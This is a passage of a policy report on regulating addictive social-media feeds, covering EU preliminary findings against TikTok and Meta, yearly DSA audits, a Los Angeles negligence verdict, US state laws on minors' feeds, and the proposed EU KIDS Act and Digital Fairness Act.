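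The Commission found TikTok's existing protections too weak because users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents needed time and technical knowledge to set up the controls (Help Net Security, *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm*, 2026). It suggested that TikTok phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

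*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine, 6% of that, would be about $11 billion. The Commission's first fine under the DSA was far smaller. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, it fined X about £104 million in December 2025, partly because X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts it had verified.

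On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Facebook and Instagram, naming endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (Moon, 2026, in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). The finding was still preliminary in November (Fakti.bg, *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*). In such cases the company may inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides.

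A further preliminary finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerns ranking more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce this risk.

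Evidence on such "rabbit holes" is mixed. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies in which TikTok's feed drew children who engaged with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal material. But in the audit by Pecher and colleagues, the feed led accounts away from three of four polarising subjects. Both findings can be right, because TikTok's feed may treat some subjects very differently from others.

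*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure can harm people even when each video follows TikTok's rules. It rated the whole category of "online engagement risks" medium-high before protective measures and medium afterwards, but did not rate repeated recommendations separately.

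TikTok's main protection is a set of "dispersion" models that break up runs of similar videos. The assessment doesn't state how much repetition they allow. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that the rules permit, so removals can't show whether someone still gets several sad videos in a row. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by how they changed the feed. Adoption can be high even if people who press "not interested" see the same videos a week later.

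### What the yearly audits test

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first round of audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It focuses on the rules about ranking choices, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data.

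The auditors followed an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect documents, settings and samples of code, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. Each check covers one moment. This suits an approval process in an accounts department, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, better than it suits a feed, which changes with every user's behaviour.

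An auditor who only selected Instagram's chronological feed and checked that the newest posts came first would miss the fault in the Dutch case, which appeared only when users left the feed and came back. To discover that later viewing cancels a "not interested" press, an auditor would have to use the account for days or weeks.

Solarova and colleagues found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and often lacked technical depth. This is partly because the law sets no specific threshold for evidence and does not define phrases such as "plain and intelligible language". They also cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checks only that each recommendation has an explanation would not notice that these explanations are false.

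Solarova and colleagues propose testing the feeds with simulated users. They have a professional interest in recommending this, because one of the four, Pecher, also led the TikTok audit of polarising subjects. Still, Kaplan and colleagues used cloned accounts to find that topics returned after a "not interested" press, which a review of TikTok's documents could hardly have shown. Auditors who depend financially on the platform also have a conflict of interest, and Solarova and colleagues mention rotating or publicly funded auditors as possible solutions.

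### The Los Angeles verdict

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so pressure on feeds comes mainly from lawsuits and state laws. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial of early 2026 challenged the design of Instagram and YouTube instead. Her lawyers argued that the companies had negligently designed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay and had failed to warn young users, and that this had contributed to her depression and other harm. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

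In March the jury found both remaining companies negligent. It awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. Both companies rejected the verdict. The legal theory is still open to dispute on appeal, because it is hard to separate a feed's design from the videos it selects, which are the reason people scroll.

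Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but this was a test case among thousands of similar claims. If 1,000 plaintiffs won as much, the total would be $6 billion, enough to change how a company weighs a protective feature against a small loss of engagement. The verdict doesn't order either company to honour users' stated wishes or give users a right to a persistent setting. It would affect overrides indirectly, because a company that removed a working control, or knew from its internal research that teenagers couldn't stop when they wanted to, would find it harder to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

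### State laws on feeds for minors

California and New York each passed a law in 2024 that bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The laws use this term for feeds that select or rank posts using information associated with the user or their device. Both laws make exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules for applying it.

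For minors without parental consent, these laws largely prevent the first two kinds of override, because platforms can't use their past behaviour to predict what will keep them on the feed. But the laws apply to any personalised feed, whatever it is optimised for. A platform would need a parent's permission to rank posts by a teenager's predicted survey answers, just as it would to rank them by predicted replies. Once a parent agrees, the platform can go back to ranking by engagement, and the ban doesn't require it to follow the teenager's instructions.

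The main legal objection is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects choosing and ordering posts as a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised this protection for platforms that apply their own standards to the posts they carry. It left open whether the protection extends to feeds that respond only to how users behave. If it doesn't, a platform that ranks posts purely by user behaviour would have a weaker defence than one that promotes posts it considers valuable.

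NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, also challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law standing but blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. It held that NetChoice couldn't challenge the feed rules on behalf of all its members, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued in their own names. Those cases depend on the details of each ranking system, so the companies may have to explain how much editorial judgement goes into their feeds.

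### Off switches and defaults in the new proposals

Australia's proposed right to opt out of algorithms has a similar aim to Article 38. As in the Dutch case, its value would depend partly on how easily people can find the option and whether it stays on. Like Article 38, it would let users leave a personalised feed but would not make that feed match what they say they want.

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two further laws. The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September, covers services used by under-18s, and the Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, covers consumers of all ages. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

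| | EU KIDS Act (under-18s) | Digital Fairness Act (all consumers) |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scrolling | Banned without stopping points | Allowed, with an off switch |
| Notifications | None during sleeping hours | Off switch for those unrelated to the user's activity |
| Control over recommendations | Minors can control, tune and reset them | No equivalent among the addictive-design controls |
| Who must act | The platform | The user |

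According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*, the KIDS Act would also ban profiling-based feeds that draw minors into rabbit holes, and require very large platforms to prove that their services are safe by design. The platforms would submit a compliance plan to the Commission and an independent auditor. This could catch a product decision that weakens protection before it affects teenagers. A right to tune recommendations would also address cases where a feed's ranking score outweighs what users say they want, but only if their settings count for more than one small term in that score.

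Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people turn off features that encourage excessive or compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using an app every day. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred that the features stay off unless people opt in, though these respondents are not a representative sample of Europeans.

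Experience with defaults, such as Meta's with hidden like counts, suggests that few people would use an off switch. The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt similarly said in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that the proposal puts all the responsibility on users even though the apps' design undermines their choices. The Commission could reply that many adults like autoplay and that a switch respects that preference.

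The switch would also leave the ranking score unchanged, so someone who turned off endless scrolling could still see a provocative post from a stranger at the top of every page. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also worries that companies could use the switch as a defence against claims that a feature is manipulative in itself.

Other parts of the proposal could do more. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then treat a design that unfairly prolongs scrolling like one that unfairly induces a purchase. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. A company that hid the off switch, or turned autoplay back on after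 an update, could therefore be breaking the law even if the switch existed.

Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. This would close the gap left by the exceptions in Article 25 of the DSA, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could investigate large cross-border violations itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

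Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text. Even if they agreed within a year of the proposal, companies would have until about the end of 2028 to provide the off switch, because the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.
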